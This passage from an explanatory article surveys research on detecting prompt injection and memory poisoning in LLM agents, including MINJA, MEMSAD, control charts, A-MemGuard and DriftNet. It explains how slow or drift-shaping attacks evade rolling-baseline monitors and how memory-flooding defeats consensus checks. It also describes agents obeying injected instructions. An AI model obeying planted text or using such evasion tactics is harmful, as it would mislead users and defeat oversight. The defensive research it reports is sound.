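Checking a document only once can miss some effects of injected text. A series of small edits can gradually make an agent's memory inaccurate. A page that no search has returned for months can suddenly start to appear in answers. An agent can read an email halfway through a task and start doing something else.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* explains why poisoned memories are hard to spot within one session. Planting an entry looks like an ordinary write, and using it later looks like an ordinary read. If the two happen in different sessions, neither session's log contains both, so the survey argues for auditing memory across sessions.

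### How repetition hides the source

Evidence of an attack can also disappear over time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on groups of agents, honest agents read the attacker's messages and repeated parts of them. Suppose five agents discuss how to claim a train fare, and one recommends the fake portal. In the first round, its message differs from the other four. If three of the others have adopted the claim by the third round, the outlier is now the honest agent that still recommends the form.

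The table shows how well two signals separated attackers from honest agents. The scores appear to be AUROC values, averaged over the three attacks that keep messages close to legitimate ones. With early pruning, the system blocked low-confidence messages before other agents received them.

| Round | Embedding, no pruning | Confidence, no pruning | Embedding, early pruning | Confidence, early pruning |
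|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Without pruning, the embedding signal was no better than guessing by the third round, and the confidence signal was only slightly better. Early pruning preserved most of the confidence signal but did less for the embedding signal, which was weak from the start. Under the obvious attack, both signals were still at 0.86 or above in the third round without pruning, so the signals fade mostly when the messages are stealthy.

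The signals also faded faster when more agents were linked to each other. Zhang and colleagues built random networks in which each possible link had a set probability of existing. At a probability of 0.1, the attack succeeded in 16 per cent of cases by the final round. At 0.5 it succeeded in 28 per cent, and in a fully connected network in 48 per cent. The AUROC fell below a set cut-off in the third round in the sparsest network and in the first round in the fully connected one.

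These figures combine two effects. In a dense network, more agents receive the attacker's messages directly, so the attack would probably succeed more often even if the signals didn't fade. A sparse network also carries less honest information between agents, which could make their answers worse when nobody is attacking.

### Checking text when it arrives

The fading signals are a reason to check text when someone writes it or the system first receives it, before there are any copies. Waiting also gives planted text more chances to reach users.

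The MINJA attack affected only 14 per cent of target questions in Gowda's tests, but Gowda calculates that the chance of at least one retrieval reaches 90 per cent within four sessions. If each question independently had a 14 per cent chance, reaching 90 per cent would take about 16 questions, since 1 − 0.86¹⁶ ≈ 0.91.

However, an early check has the least evidence to use, because nobody has retrieved the entry yet and no agent has acted on it. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which detectors based on language models missed 66 per cent of poisoned memory entries, often because the entries looked harmless in isolation. Later checks are therefore still necessary.

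### How much history to keep

A later check needs a baseline to compare with, but legitimate text changes as the company changes. A rolling baseline accounts for this by using only the most recent *m* observations. A small *m* makes the baseline noisy, while a large *m* makes it stale by including observations from before recent changes.

Gowda derives the best compromise for MEMSAD, the detector that compares new memories with past questions. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the scores and *Δ* the amount by which their true average moves at each step. Leaving out constants in the noise term, the error in the baseline is about

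*σ*/√*m* + *mΔ*/2.

The first term is the random error in an average of *m* scores. The second is there because the average of the last *m* scores describes the situation about *m*/2 steps ago. The sum is smallest at

*m* = (*σ*/*Δ*)^(2/3).

Suppose *σ* is 0.08 and the average drifts by 0.00008 per step. The ratio is 1,000, so the best window is about 100.

| Window | Error from noise | Error from staleness | Total |
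|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 400 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.020 |

If the drift were eight times faster, the best window would shrink to 25 and the smallest possible error would double to 0.024.

The result gives only the order of magnitude. A defender also has to estimate the standard deviation, and including Gowda's bound for that estimate would triple the noise term at MEMSAD's usual setting and raise the best window to about 208. The defender also has to know how fast legitimate text drifts. The theorem assumes slow drift, which Gowda lists as a limitation, but a company's help pages can change overnight when it buys another firm.

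The formula also takes the drift as given, but an attacker can cause it. In the earlier example, legitimate entries have a mean score of 0.45 and the threshold is 0.16 higher, at 0.61. Suppose an attacker who can keep adding entries raises the average score by 0.0005 per step. The average over a window of 100 lags by about 50 steps, or 0.025, so the attacker's typical entries stay well below the rolling threshold. After 400 steps, the current average is 0.65 and the rolling threshold is about 0.785. An entry that scores 0.75 then passes, although the original threshold would have rejected it.

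In MEMSAD, an attacker could also shape the history of questions. Gowda acknowledges that the detection guarantee no longer holds if a colluding user does this.

### Control charts for groups of agents

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested fixed and rolling baselines on simulated agents. A control chart, a tool from manufacturing, tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement moves more than a set number of standard deviations from its mean.

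Five agents answered 50 questions from their own stored notes and learned by asking each other. The correct answers to 10 of the questions changed during the simulation, so honest agents had to keep updating their answers. The monitor turned all the agents' answers at each step into embeddings, then reduced the differences between steps to one number for the whole group.

The chart raised repeated alarms with a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, even though no agent was hostile. The measurement mostly stayed within the limits when the chart used a rolling baseline of 200 steps.

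The researchers then made one agent hostile from step 400. It replaced a growing share of its answers with a planted phrase, up to 75 per cent. When it reached that rate within 10 steps, the rolling chart clearly showed the attack. When it took 800 steps, the limits drifted along with the measurement and the chart mostly showed nothing unusual. The honest agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden attack, but under the slow one it declined gradually and settled at a lower level.

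Helm and colleagues also prove two results about rolling baselines. The first is that the chart can detect a sudden, permanent change only while the window still contains data from before the change. With a 200-step window, the alarm rate returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate 200 steps after the change.

The second result is that slow attacks add almost no alarms. An attacker who controls enough agents can spread the same number of false answers over a longer time and still shift the group by any amount up to some ceiling. For example, 100 false answers over 200 steps is one every two steps, but over 20,000 steps it is one every 200.

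This proof assumes that the shift depends on the total number of false answers, however long they take, so it doesn't cover a group that corrects old errors as quickly as new ones arrive. It also assumes that honest measurements are independent and have a stable distribution, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge was not true even in their own simulation.

A different kind of chart, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up small deviations that would not trigger an alarm individually. It can still miss a slow enough attacker if its baseline is rolling, while a fixed baseline lets honest changes add up until they trigger an alarm. Using both kinds of chart might leave attackers with fewer ways to time their false answers. Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both tolerate all honest learning and detect every attacker.

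A live monitor would also have less information than theirs, which used the whole simulation, including later steps, to calculate each measurement. It would have to rely on an earlier reference period, which an attacker could already have influenced. Their chart shows only that the group has changed, so someone would still have to find the agent responsible.

### Sudden rises in retrieval

*Semantic Chameleon* also proposes flagging a document that the search used to return rarely but suddenly returns often, because a dormant planted document may have become active. The paper doesn't test this method, since a test would need data from a system in use over a long period.

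False alarms could be the main difficulty. Suppose each of the company's 1,000 help pages appears twice a week on average, and the monitor flags any page that appears ten or more times in a week. If appearances were random and independent, this would cause only two or three false alarms a year. But employees often ask about the same thing at once, such as expense claims before a deadline or parking permits when a new office opens, and these bursts would add more. Like checks on the other retrieval patterns, this monitor would also miss the edit to the expenses page.

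### Comparing a memory with the agent's other memories

Wei and colleagues designed A-MemGuard to check memories when an agent retrieves them for a task. For each retrieved memory, a language model explains how the memory applies to the task, and the system reduces the explanation to a chain of linked items. It then measures how much each chain differs from the others and drops any memory whose chain differs too much.

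In the paper's example, one of an agent's memories is an instruction to put urgent-looking emails first. This seems reasonable until a phishing email arrives and the instruction leads the agent to favour the attacker's message. Most of the agent's other memories would not lead it to do that, so comparing them with this one exposes the problem.

The second part of A-MemGuard is meant to stop errors from compounding. If a planted memory causes a bad decision and the agent saves that decision as an example, its next decision can draw on two bad examples. The system saves each rejected chain in a separate store of lessons. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one of them.

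Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduced the success of direct attacks on a healthcare agent by over 97 per cent. It reduced the success of indirect attacks by over 60 per cent. In an indirect attack, the attacker can get the agent to save something only by interacting with it. Accuracy on harmless tasks was also higher with A-MemGuard than with the other defences they tested.

These tests assume that only a small share of the memories are malicious. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged entries that agree with each other, because these entries become the consensus. The comparison also needs at least two memories. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard for its own experiments, skips the check when there is only one.

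Like the contradiction filters, A-MemGuard could reject the first correct memory of a genuine new portal. It would then save that memory's reasoning as a lesson, which would count against later correct memories.

### Reading what the agent did next

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a detector that checks the log of a finished task for signs that an agent obeyed injected text. Each step in the log records the agent's stated reasoning, the tool it used, the input it gave the tool and the result.

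DriftNet turns each step into an embedding and adds four numbers describing the email addresses and web links in the agent's action, mainly whether they are outside the user's known contacts and sites. A small neural network then processes all the steps together. It predicts whether an injection succeeded and gives every step one of four labels: ordinary, the point where the injection entered, hijacked, or an injection that the agent resisted.

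The training and test data come from AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic logs with 71,024 labelled steps, covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical tasks. The 1,722 test logs are based on task templates that did not appear in training. The table compares DriftNet with a simple classifier that uses features such as suspicious keywords and the number of outside recipients.

| Kind of log | Logs | Flagged by DriftNet | Flagged by simple classifier |
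|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeyed until the end | 450 | 99.8% | 90.2% |
| Agent obeyed for one or two steps | 208 | 98.6% | 11.1% |
| Agent obeyed after a delay | 117 | 93.2% | 17.1% |
| Agent resisted | 218 | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 204 | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary | 525 | 1.5% | 9.0% |

DriftNet also identified the step where the injection entered in 98.7 per cent of the successful attacks. Knowing the step, an operator can tell which source to distrust and which later actions to check or reverse.

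The results may not carry over to real agents, because one language model generated all the logs, including the attacks. Logs set in the same fictional world, with the same user and company, also tend to belong to the same category, which is an accidental clue. A rule based only on a log's world would classify 86.9 per cent of logs correctly, compared with 55.0 per cent for always choosing the more common category. DriftNet's embeddings include names and addresses, so it could be using this clue to classify whole logs, but the clue can't explain how it finds the right step within a log.

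Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 26 of DriftNet's errors. In 9 of the 12 missed attacks, the step labelled as the entry point contained no readable instruction, so flaws in the data may partly explain these misses. A different threshold would correct few of the errors, because DriftNet gave 11 of the missed attacks a probability below 0.12 and 12 of the 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99.

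Successful attacks made up 45 per cent of the test logs, far more than a company should expect. DriftNet wrongly flagged 14 of the other 947 logs, or 1.5 per cent. If one task in 1,000 involved a successful attack, only about 6 per cent of DriftNet's alarms would be correct.

The logs are also short, at 3 to 11 steps. A delayed instruction can take effect much later or in another session, so the log of the harmful action may not include the step where the instruction entered. Because DriftNet reads finished logs, it can help clean up after an attack but can't prevent one. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it on unfinished logs but have not tested this.

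They also didn't test attackers who know about the detector. In 11 of the 12 missed attacks, the hijacked actions involved no outside address or website. For example, one agent froze a bank card. An attacker could deliberately choose such actions. In host security, where detectors monitor what programs do on a computer, *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) reports that attackers have already evaded behavioural detectors by making their activity look harmless.

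The false claim about the expenses portal may not change the assistant's actions. When an employee asks how to claim a train fare, the assistant searches the help pages, reads the right one and answers from it. It would have taken the same steps if nobody had altered the page.
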